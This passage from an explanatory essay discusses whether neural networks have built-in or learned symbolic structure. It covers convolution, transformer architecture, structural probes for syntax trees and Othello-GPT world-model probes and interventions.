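Samuels also considered Fodor's example of a pill that gives someone a knowledge of Latin by rearranging their brain chemistry. Psychology cannot explain this change, but it would be odd to call the Latin innate. Samuels therefore added that an innate structure must arise in the normal course of development. Mallon and Weinberg (2006), in *Innateness as Closed Process Invariance*, object that this addition looks designed only to deal with such counterexamples. They also doubt that anyone can say where psychological explanation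 ends and biological explanation begins.

That boundary is easier to draw for artificial networks, because engineers know when training starts and which steps change the weights in response to data. We only need to specify which learning process we mean, since the same structure can be learned relative to one process and built in relative to a later one. A network can also have a built-in bias towards a structure without having the structure itself built in. For example, if a network's design makes syntax trees easy to acquire but the untrained network has none, any trees it acquires are learned.

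Khalidi, in *Innate Cognitive Capacities*, calls a capacity innate if it tends to appear when the input is much poorer than the capacity. By this standard, a network's design would contribute more to a rule if the network learned it from ten examples than if it needed ten million.

### Convolution: an assumption in the wiring

Convolution, the technique behind LeCun's image networks, is a clear case of built-in structure. Take a row of six pixels with brightness values 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 5 and a filter with two weights, −1 and 1. The network places the filter over each pair of neighbouring pixels, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it and adds the products. The second pair gives (−1 × 0) + (1 × 5) = 5, and every other pair gives zero:

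0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 5 → 0, 5, 0, 0, 0

The filter has found the edge between dark and light. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the response moves with it:

0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 → 0, 0, 5, 0, 0

This property is called translation equivariance. It holds whatever the two weights are, so an untrained network already has it and training cannot remove it. Training determines only what the filter detects. The design also uses only two weights, while connecting all six inputs separately to all five outputs would take 30.

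In a 2017 debate, Marcus told LeCun that this was innate structure, and pointed out that LeCun had once called it "a priori knowledge of the task". Buckner answers that the assumption is domain-general, because it also helps with non-spatial data. Both can be right, because the assumption is built in but much less specific than, say, an innate geometry.

Convolution builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, a fully connected network could learn as well as before, but a convolutional network would lose its advantage because neighbouring pixels would no longer come from the same part of the picture. Convolution is not symbolic structure, however, because a filter does not combine discrete elements into anything like a sentence or an equation.

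### What a transformer has before training

A transformer has fewer assumptions of this kind about space, but it is not blank either.

**Discrete tokens.** A sequence of tokens is already a simple symbolic structure, because the tokens are discrete and their order matters, although they form no hierarchy. Long points out that a child has to discover which noises are words and which differences in sound affect meaning, whereas a model that reads text is given its tokens. The vocabulary usually comes from a separate program that repeatedly merges pieces that often occur together in a body of text. The vocabulary is therefore built in relative to the network's training, although the program derived it from data.

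A **shared embedding table** gives a word the same embedding wherever it appears. This provides recurring constituents, which are part of what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. But the table does not determine how words combine, and before training "cats" is no closer to "dogs" than to "the". The table makes symbolic structure easier to learn, but the only such structure it supplies is the identity of each token.

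Within a layer, the network uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns about a word in one place can help it with the same word elsewhere. Marcus's network for copying binary numbers didn't share weights this way, which is why it failed on the last digit. Shared weights give the network an operation that applies in many places, which is one ingredient of a general rule, but training has to determine what the operation is.

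**Content-based attention.** In many older networks, the wiring fixed which inputs each unit combined. An attention head instead links words according to their vectors, so it can connect a verb to its subject whether they are two words apart or twenty. Of the built-in features, this mechanism looks the most like symbolic machinery because it resembles looking up an item in a computer's memory. But the network has to learn which words to link. In an untrained transformer, the queries and keys come from small random weights, so the scores are nearly equal and the head roughly averages the vectors it can see, which obscures who did what to whom.

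The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* raises the possibility that attention gives transformers a hidden bias towards hierarchy, since its function is to find dependencies between non-adjacent elements. Reading the code would not rule this out. Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman have proposed testing for such a bias by training a network on many different datasets and checking whether it keeps arriving at the same hypothesis.

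Position vectors give the network information about word order. Without them, if every position could attend to every other, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would produce the same three output vectors in a different order. The vector for "cats" would be the same whether the cats were chasing or being chased. Language models also get some information about order from the rule that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because the first token can then attend only to itself while the third can attend to all three. Both mechanisms provide the order of the words but not a syntax tree.

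The training objective contains no rules of grammar, but it can still favor learning some, because identifying the subject helps to predict the verb. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from the objective that a model only predicts tokens, an error they call the "redescription fallacy". But even when learning a structure would lower the loss, a network may not learn it.

Apart from the ordered tokens, an untrained transformer has no symbolic structure that a linguist would recognise, such as nouns, phrases or rules of agreement. But it does have several features that would help it learn them.

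### Copies, inherited weights and automated search

Suppose an engineer copies the weights of a trained network into a new one. The copy has never processed a training example, but it has all the structure of the original. This is like the Latin pill, except that Samuels's appeal to normal development does not help much, because most working networks come into existence by copying. Under the definition given earlier, whether structure is built in depends on which process we are considering. The copy's structure is learned relative to the original network's training and built in relative to anything the copy learns later. The relevant process for the origin claim is the original training, because the claim concerns whether a general learner could have acquired the structure at all.

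The same applies when a network's starting weights come from earlier learning. A company might take a model trained on general text and train it further on legal documents. If the model handles the grammar of contracts well after seeing only a few, this does not show that a blank network could have learned it from the same few examples. Researchers sometimes train a network beforehand specifically to give it a bias towards language. The idea that a learner can acquire its bias is old. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) proposed a way for a program to extend its language for describing concepts when that language was too limited.

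An architecture can also come from an automated search, which generates many designs, trains a network with each, keeps the best and varies them. The winning design is built in before any one network starts training, but the search selected it based on how well trained networks performed. Alan Turing described something similar in 1950. He compared the structure of a "child machine" to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

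Long sees no principled reason to deny that evolution responds to evidence, even though the evidence is coarse. Natural selection depends on whether an animal reproduced, but doesn't track what happened to it at each moment of its life. In *5 myths about learning and innateness*, Marcus mocks this way of speaking and reports that someone told him the structure of the hand was learned. His complaint is fair if "learned" means "not innate", but we can consistently say that evolution found the structure of the hand by trial and error and that each child is born with it.

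### Does pretraining correspond to evolution or to childhood?

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. What we could learn about people from its results depends on whether it resembles evolution or childhood.

One reason to compare pretraining to evolution is that a pretrained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Children also learn quickly, and nativists attribute this to what evolution gave them. Pretraining would then be the source of the model's start-up software. Like evolution, pretraining is also slow and resource-intensive, and begins without knowledge of any domain. Long considers evolution a strong argument against the view that human-level AI requires nativism, because evolution produced human intelligence without anyone putting in domain-specific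 knowledge at the start.

But a genome is a poor match for a set of trained weights. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, which fit in about 750 megabytes. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much. A genome is too small to specify each of the brain's estimated 100 trillion connections separately, and Buckner cites the neuroscientist Anthony Zador's argument that genes are more likely to provide general rules for wiring. Pretraining also teaches a model things nobody is born knowing, such as English spelling and the names of capital cities.

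These facts favour the comparison with childhood. A single network starts with untrained connections, adjusts them in response to what it encounters and ends up with a particular language. The most obvious difficulty with the comparison is the amount of data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an estimate that children hear between two and seven million words a year, or at most 70 million by the age of ten. Llama 3.1 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, over 200,000 times as many. Tokens and words are not quite the same, but the difference is small next to this gap. Children also see what people are talking about and get responses when they speak, while a model in pretraining usually has only the text.

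There is a good case for rejecting the comparisons of training to evolution and to a child's learning, because neither evolution nor a newborn's learning draws on written text. The people who wrote the training text had human brains, had been children and had learned from earlier generations. Their writing reflects all of this, so a model can learn from the same pages both patterns that come from people's genes and patterns that come from their schooling.

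This last view seems the most accurate, but choosing between the views matters less for machines than for people. Structure that was absent from the random weights and appears during pretraining is learned, whatever pretraining resembles. A nativist about children could accept this and still reply that pretraining played the role of evolution, so the structure it produced corresponds to something children have at birth.

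## Syntax trees in the vectors of language models

Identifying the subject of a sentence can help a language model predict both the form of the verb and what happens later in the text. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food." The chef is out of food, even though the sentence contains the words "the store was out of food." The story is therefore more likely to continue with the chef stocking up and returning to the restaurant than with the chef having to try another store. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether networks trained only to predict words had syntax trees in their vectors.

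### Turning a tree into distances

Hewitt and Manning used dependency trees, which link words directly to each other instead of grouping them into phrases. In "cats chase dogs", the verb is linked to "cats" and to "dogs". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "cats" is at distance 1 from "chase" and distance 2 from "dogs". Given all the distances, one can redraw the tree by linking each pair of words at distance 1.

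Vectors have distances too. Suppose that "cats" is at (1, 0), "chase" at (0, 0) and "dogs" at (0, 1). The squared distance between two points is the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates:

- "cats" and "chase": 1² + 0² = 1
- "chase" and "dogs": 0² + 1² = 1
- "cats" and "dogs": 1² + 1² = 2

These are the tree distances. Ordinary distances would be 1, 1 and about 1.41. Placing the words on a straight line would give ordinary distances of 1, 1 and 2, but this fails for "cats often chase dogs", where the verb has three links. Each pair of the other three words would have to be on opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible. Squared distances still work, with the verb at (0, 0, 0) and the others at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

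A network's vectors also have to carry information about meaning, spelling and much else, which can hide the tree. Add a third coordinate for the topic, say, so that "cats" is at (1, 0, 5), "chase" at (0, 0, −2) and "dogs" at (0, 1, 3). The squared distances become 50, 26 and 6, and the two nouns are now the closest pair. The probe therefore multiplies every vector by a matrix B, a table of weights that turns one vector into another. In this example, B only has to drop the third coordinate. In general it can form any weighted sums of the coordinates. If h(*i*) is the network's vector for word *i*, the predicted tree distance between words *i* and *j* is:

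squared length of B × (h(*i*) − h(*j*))

Training adjusts B to make these predictions as close as possible to the real tree distances in nearly 40,000 sentences. Most of the sentences come from the Wall Street Journal, and people had already worked out the syntax of all of them. The network's own weights stay fixed. The same B is used for every sentence, so any difference between the predicted trees of two sentences must come from the network's vectors.

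For a new sentence, a program computes the distance between every pair of words and links the closest pair. It then keeps adding the shortest remaining link that doesn't close a loop until all the words are connected, which produces a minimum spanning tree. The tree's undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of the true links that it contains. The score ignores direction (which of two linked words depends on the other) and labels (whether the link is, for example, that of a subject or an object). Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to predict how deep each word is in the tree, which supplies the direction.

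### The scores for trained and untrained networks

They tested ELMo, a recurrent network, and BERT, a transformer trained to fill in words missing from a text. They compared these networks with simpler sources of vectors or trees.

| Source | Links recovered (UUAS) |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word embeddings, with no context or word order | 26.8% |
| A chain that links each word to the next | 48.9% |
| Average of the sentence's embeddings, giving nearby words more weight | 51.7% |
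| ELMo's embeddings passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first trained layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The chain does well because many English words depend on a neighbour; it gets "cats chase dogs" completely right, for example. A score of 60% is therefore much less impressive than it sounds. At 82.5%, a 21-word sentence would still have three or four of its 20 links wrong.

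The comparison with the untrained layer is the most important evidence on whether this structure is learned or built in. The untrained layer is the same size as ELMo's but keeps its random starting weights. Even random weights mix information from neighbouring words into each vector, and the probe can use this information, though Hewitt and Manning found that the resulting trees were mostly simple variations on a chain. The trained layer scores 17.2 points higher with the same probe, so that difference is learned.

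They also found that the syntax occupies few dimensions. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 entries, but the trees did not improve when B produced vectors with more than 64 or 128 entries.

Later models give broadly similar results. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), structural probes on 13 models recovered 56% to 67% of links at each model's best layer. Scores rose from the embeddings to the middle layers and fell somewhat towards the output. The test sentences differ from those used for BERT, so these figures don't show that newer models encode less syntax than BERT.

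### Recoverable, encoded and used

A trained reader can work out the tree of a printed sentence, so the tree is recoverable from the print. If the printer adds brackets, as in "[cats [chase dogs]]", the print also encodes the tree. Someone may still read the sentence without paying attention to the brackets. The same distinctions apply to a network:

- **Recoverable:** a probe can be trained to compute the structure from the network's vectors.
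- **Encoded:** the vectors themselves lay the structure out in a regular way, so that the probe only has to read it off.
- **Used:** the network's later computation depends on the structure, so editing it changes the output as predicted.

If the vectors preserve the words and their order, a powerful enough probe with enough training data could recover syntax trees by learning to parse. The difference between recoverable and encoded structure is one of degree, because it depends on how much of the parsing the probe does. This is why Hewitt and Manning restricted their probe to a single matrix, and why other researchers have looked for ways to measure the probe's contribution.

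### How much of the work does the probe do?

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes giving the probe a second task that has nothing to do with language. Suppose the real task is to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence, so "cat" might always be number 17. The network can't have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the probe's scores on the two tasks selectivity.

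They also made a control task for dependency links. Each word in the vocabulary received a random rule, which was to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. They ran both kinds of task on ELMo's first layer:

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear probe | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, probe with a hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
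| Links, probe using products of vector entries | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Links, probe with a hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The probe with a hidden layer is a small neural network. It recovered more links than the simpler probe, but it learned the random rules slightly better than the real ones, so its higher score is poor evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 left its accuracy on parts of speech almost unchanged and cut its score on the random labels to 80.6, but even the simple probes could memorise a good deal.

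The choice of probe can also change which layer appears to encode more grammar. A linear probe labelled parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read from that layer.

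A probe's results also depend on how it is trained. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the structural probe's matrix but trained it to produce the right tree instead of the right distance for every pair of words. On a multilingual version of BERT, the new probe recovered more links than the original in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the original was better at ranking the distances between words. Both probes used the same vectors, so neither score can directly measure how much syntax the vectors contain.

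A reviewer objected that training on whole trees made it impossible to say whether the probe had discovered trees "organically". Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe also learns from trees drawn by people, but in the form of distances. An important limitation is that the probe is trained to find the structure its annotators chose, and would miss any other way a network might organise sentences. But the human trees don't explain the whole result. The same training gave only 26.8% on ELMo's word embeddings, because those vectors don't contain the information that B would need.

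### Nonsense words and distant subjects

A probe might also predict links from word meanings. In "The chef who went to the store cooked dinner", it could link "chef" to "cooked" because chefs cook. Control tasks don't rule this out. A better test is a grammatical sentence that makes no sense, such as Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously."

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced many of the words in real English sentences with invented ones, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The invented words had the right endings for their part of speech, so the syntax trees stayed the same. They trained the probes on vectors from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) for normal sentences and tested them on the altered ones. With the tree-trained probe, scores fell by an average of 15.4 points, though BERT still scored 20.4 points above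 a baseline that used only word vectors and positions. The structural probe did worse. BERT's lead over a baseline that always predicts the most common tree shape shrank by 53%, and GPT-2 fell slightly below the chain baseline.

So the probes had relied partly on meaning, and earlier scores probably overstated how much pure syntax they found. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell deliberately drew no conclusion about the networks, because a probe trained on normal sentences may learn to use meaning when it helps, even if the vectors also contain a purely syntactic signal. The two researchers wanted to train the probes on nonsense too, but didn't have enough invented words.

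Distance between words is another problem. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained probes on BERT-large and two 7-billion-parameter language models, Mistral and Llama 2. They tested the probes on ordinary English and on 80,000 artificial sentences that varied one feature at a time. Adding adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", made the probes much less likely to link the two. At a distance of three words, accuracy had already dropped by about 40 percentage points.

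The probes were less accurate when another noun came between the subject and its verb. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", they tended to link "are" to both "keys" and "cabinet". They also did badly on links deep in the tree. At a depth of ten, one of the probes was about as accurate as a tree drawn from the model's raw vectors, without a trained matrix. Accuracy depended little on how predictable the words were, which is some evidence that the probes don't only pick up familiar word combinations, though all of these sentences used real words.

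Despite these errors, the probes did far better overall than raw vectors or a baseline based on word order. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several explanations for the errors. Most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, which may bias the probe toward such links. The models may encode syntax in a form that no single matrix can extract, or their representations may be wrong. Probe scores alone cannot distinguish between the last two explanations, which have opposite implications for how much syntax the models have learned.

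A single percentage also mixes easy links with hard ones. An article such as "the" is usually close to its noun, while a subject can be far from its verb. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) therefore scores each of 42 grammatical relations separately.

### Do models with better trees have better grammar?

If a network relied on the tree that a probe recovers, one might expect networks with more accurate trees to make fewer grammatical mistakes. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Manning, who helped invent the structural probe, was a co-author.

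Agarwal and colleagues tested the models' grammar with BLiMP, a set of 67 tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The sentences in a pair differ slightly, and a model passes if it gives the higher probability to the only one that is acceptable English. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on each model, applied them to the acceptable sentences and checked whether the probe scores predicted the models' BLiMP results.

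Across all of BLiMP, differences in the structural probe's score accounted for only about 5% of the variation in grammatical accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Of the 13 areas of grammar, only one showed a significant relationship, the agreement of words like "himself" and "themselves" with the nouns they refer to. Even this may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained to recover similarities in word meaning rather than syntax was a good predictor of results on irregular word forms, where no connection was expected.

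The overall score might be too coarse, since a test of verb agreement mainly depends on one link. For four of the hardest tests, the researchers therefore looked only at the link that mattered, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of them, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong about 40–60% of the time in most models, roughly as often as two unrelated coin tosses would agree.

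This is strong evidence against using probe scores to rank models by their grammar, but weaker evidence that the models don't use syntax trees. The probe may extract the tree badly, as the results for distant words suggest, while the network has a better version of it. Agarwal and colleagues also did not intervene on the tree to test how the output changes.

One later result suggests the opposite. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) describes a way of adding information from parse trees to two existing models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. This raised probe scores, mainly in the lower and upper layers, as well as scores on BLiMP and another test of grammatical acceptability. Comparing each model with a modified version of itself removes many of the differences between unrelated models. But the added trees could have improved the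 probe scores and the grammar scores separately, without the first improvement causing the second.

### When a probe succeeds and the model fails

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who is to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. Linguists call this relation "control", which is unrelated to control tasks. Choosing the nearest noun gives the right answer for "told" but the wrong one for "promised".

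Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, asked seven models who would leave in sentences like these, and trained probes to answer the same question from the models' vectors. In the most extreme case, the version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters was right on 25% of the "promised" sentences, while the probe was right on 90%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode the relation but often fail to use it in their answers.

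The test has only 48 sentences across English, Chinese and German. Of these, 24 are the "promised" type, so 25% means six right answers. The probe's score is the best from any layer and any of five combinations of word positions, and choosing the best of so many results on so few sentences makes the probe look better than it is.

A probe may also recover a relation that the network does not encode. All eight German sentences of the "promised" type use the same verb, *versprach*, so a probe could learn that *versprach* goes with the first noun even if the network had recorded only which verb it was. To check for this, Lu and colleagues trained probes without any of the sentences that used a given verb, then tested them on those sentences. For the six smaller models, including the one with the 25% score, the best probes for this type lost much of their accuracy. The relation was recoverable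 in these models, but the rule that connects the verb to the right noun seems to have come from the probe's training.

The probe passed the test only on the largest model, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, where its accuracy barely changed (from 96% to 94% in the standard version). This is much better evidence of encoding. The same model chose the better paraphrase of a "promised" sentence only 58% of the time in one format, but 94% and 96% of the time in two others that averaged over both orders of the answers. At least part of its apparent failure to use what it encodes therefore came from how the question was asked.

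Lu and colleagues also tried to change the models' answers. Moving the small Qwen model's vectors along the direction found by the probe corrected none of its errors, however far they were moved. Replacing whole vectors with vectors from another sentence did correct errors, and did so 37 percentage points more often when the model had answered that other sentence correctly than when it had got it wrong. The effect was largest ten layers after the layer where the probe worked best. The information that affected the answer was therefore in a different place, or a different form, from what the probe read.

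### Editing a clause boundary

Interventions give more direct evidence that a model uses syntactic information. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) studied how BERT fills the gap in "The skater the officers love ___ happy." The correct verb is "is", because the gap lies outside the relative clause "the officers love" and the verb's subject is "the skater". A verb inside the clause would have to agree with "the officers".

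They first trained eight linear classifiers to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them, which gave eight directions in the vector space. The training sentences were all in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural, so that the directions wouldn't carry information about number. To make BERT treat the gap as inside the clause, they changed the vector at the gap so that all eight classifiers put it inside, and left the rest of the vector unchanged. For example, if a negative value along a direction means "outside" and the gap has the value −2, the edit changes the sign and multiplies by four to strengthen the effect, giving +8.

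If BERT uses the clause boundary as English grammar requires, this edit should make it choose "are" more often, and it did. Editing layer 7 of BERT-base's 12 raised the probability of the wrong verb by 14 percentage points, from about 8%. The opposite edit, towards "outside", could do little overall because BERT was usually right already, but it lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points in the sentences BERT had originally got wrong.

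Several checks support this interpretation. The edits had no significant effect when the nouns were both singular or both plural, or when the sentence had no relative clause. Editing along random directions didn't produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one kind of relative clause also worked on others, such as "that the employee welcomed" and "that was welcomed by the employee", though less strongly. BERT's representation of the boundary is therefore partly shared across kinds of relative clause and partly specific to each.

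A probe could detect the boundary in every layer, but the edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers. This is the clearest example here of information that can be recovered but has not been shown to be used. Ravfogel and colleagues caution that the network might still use the information in the layers where the edits had no effect, in a way that linear edits could not change.

More recent studies have extended this approach to other constructions and larger models. In "the book that my cousin likes", "the book" is the object of "likes" although it comes before it. Linguists say it fills a gap after the verb, and questions such as "What does my cousin like?" have a similar gap. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes a 2025 study of the language model Pythia-6.9B, which found evidence of a shared representation across seven constructions of this kind. The method learns which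 direction to edit by searching for the one that best produces the intended change in the model's output. The edits had stronger effects when the subjects of the two sentences were both living things or both not, so this representation is also not purely grammatical.

Training an intervention raises the same worry as training a probe, because a flexible enough method might change the output in a way unrelated to the model's normal processing. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) therefore includes control tasks with random labels. It also checks first that the models have the grammatical ability it tries to explain. They scored at least 90% on 115 of 128 sentence templates across the languages tested.

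### Does a network need the whole tree?

Interventions show that trained networks use some grammatical information, but so far they have mostly shown this for one fact at a time. To choose "is" in the skater example, a network has to represent that the main subject is singular and that the gap is outside the relative clause. It could keep these facts in separate parts of its vector without representing the rest of the tree. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), which studies models from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, intervenes on agreement along a single direction in the vector space.

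Clauses inside clauses are harder to handle this way. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", three subjects come before any of their verbs, and a single marker for "inside a relative clause" cannot distinguish all three. Ravfogel and colleagues left such sentences out for simplicity. A convincing test of whether a network uses a tree would be to edit the position of one phrase in a nested sentence and correctly predict several changes in the output, such as the form of each verb. Attempts to edit the trees that probes recover have had mixed success. In a 2021 study by Mycal Tucker, Peng Qian and Roger Levy, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, such edits could change a model's behaviour predictably, but not reliably across models or probes.

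The evidence that training produces syntactic structure is therefore stronger than the evidence that this structure is a complete tree. The gap between trained and untrained networks counts against any version of the origin claim that requires a learner to start with grammatical categories or rules, although the architecture may still have made them easier to learn. The edits matter more than the probes for Fodor and Pylyshyn's version of the necessity claim, which requires processes that respond to the form of a representation. BERT's use of clause boundaries comes close to meeting this requirement, since it carries over to different words and different kinds of clause. But the effect is weaker in those cases, whereas a symbolic rule for relative clauses would apply equally to all of them.

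## Board positions and other world states inside sequence models

Syntax trees describe the words of a text, but many texts also describe a situation. A list of chess moves, for example, doesn't state the position of every piece, but a reader can work out the positions by playing through the moves. If a network's vectors encode those positions, they contain a world-state representation.

The idea that intelligent behaviour relies on an internal model of the world is older than AI. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads. In 1948 Edward Tolman found that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never used. Although LeCun argued against Marcus that machines can learn symbols, he holds that models that generate text one token at a time lack world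 models in principle, and he has proposed a different architecture.

Board games make good test cases because a short program can compute the correct position after any list of moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a game by its starting board, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for how a move changes the board. A network trained only on lists of moves does not receive the starting board or either rule.

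### Four grades of world model

Researchers use the term "world model" for several things, and evidence for a weaker one may not be evidence for a stronger one:

- **The state is readable.** A probe can read it from the network's vectors.
- **The state is used.** Editing it changes the network's output as predicted.
- **The updates are right everywhere.** The network tracks the state through any legal sequence, however unusual, and treats two sequences that lead to the same state alike.
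- **The model transfers.** The network draws on the state when it learns a new task about the same world.

The main alternative is a large set of local rules of thumb. A network could have thousands of rules that each work for a few squares in common positions. Someone who has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 similarly gives the same answers as someone who can multiply, until a question goes beyond the table. Together, the rules might produce a state that a probe can read and that the network uses, so the first two grades don't rule them out. Unusual sequences and new tasks are harder for such rules to handle, although enough rules could in principle cover every case.

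### Othello-GPT: a network that sees only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. If A3 holds a black disc and B3 and C3 hold white ones, Black can play D3 to turn the discs on B3 and C3 black, and a later move by White may turn them back. The list of moves therefore gives the occupied squares directly, but not the colours of the discs on them.

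Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the central four, which are already filled when the game starts. The embeddings are initialized randomly, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board at all.

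The trained network's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network's accuracy did not come simply from memorising games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while a probe with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. The control tasks for syntax showed that a flexible probe can learn a task by itself, but here the same kind of probe got 26.2% wrong when trained on vectors from an untrained network.

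A network that has learned nothing can have an error rate of only 26% because about half the squares are empty on average, and even random weights preserve some information about which moves have occurred. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter baseline, the board as it would be if no disc ever changed colour. Only accuracy beyond this baseline is evidence that the network has computed the captures.

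### Flipping a disc inside the network

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its board representation by editing it. For example, if the probe read the disc on E6 as white, they changed the network's vector in small steps, each chosen to move the probe's reading towards the same board with a black disc on E6. They repeated the edit in the later layers, which would otherwise have restored information about the original colour.

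Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. If the edited board had nine legal moves, for example, the researchers compared them with the network's top nine predictions and counted both the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them. They did this for 1,000 boards that can occur in a legal game and 1,000 that cannot.

| Boards | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
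|---|---|---|
| Possible in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Impossible in a legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The impossible boards are the more important test. No list of moves in the training data could have led to them, so the network can't have matched them to its training games. The way it gets from a board to the legal moves also works on boards that could never have come up in training. But the edits bypass the earlier step, in which the network computes the board from the moves, so they don't show that this step follows a general rule.

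### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's encoding of the board was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe is enough if it classifies each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Their probe got 99.6% of squares right at the best layer, while a linear probe for black and white got about 75%. A probe that recognised the empty squares and guessed the colour of the others at random would also get about 75%.

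A simplified example shows why the labels matter. Suppose one coordinate of the vector is +1 for a "mine" disc and −1 for a "yours" disc, and another is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's.

| Player to move | Colour of the disc | Owner coordinate | Turn coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 | +1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 |
| White | White | +1 | −1 |

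A linear probe for "mine" needs only the owner coordinate. A linear probe for colour multiplies the two coordinates by weights *a* and *b* and adds the results. The totals for the two black discs are *a* + *b* and −*a* − *b*, which average zero. The totals for the two white discs also average zero, so no threshold can separate black from white. A probe with a hidden layer succeeded because it can combine the coordinates nonlinearly.

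Othello's rule for legal moves is simpler when the pieces are described as "mine" and "yours", because it is then the same for both players, though black and white are the obvious categories for a person watching the game. Some of the network's attention heads also fit this description, since they attend only to every second move, and so only to one player's moves. A probe may therefore fail because the network lacks the structure or because the researcher looked for it under the wrong description. Nobody knew in advance which description of the Othello board would work, and the problem is worse for grammar, because linguists disagree about the right syntax trees.

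The new labels also made the edits simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the vector at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, slightly fewer than the earlier method (0.12). Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors. Adding a vector is such a simple edit that it is hard to argue the editing method itself computed the new legal moves.

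### One rule for the board, or many small ones?

Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the network's predictions can often be correct in an earlier layer than its board, which suggests that it doesn't always work out the board before the legal moves. Late in the game most squares are full, and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough. But editing the board then still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

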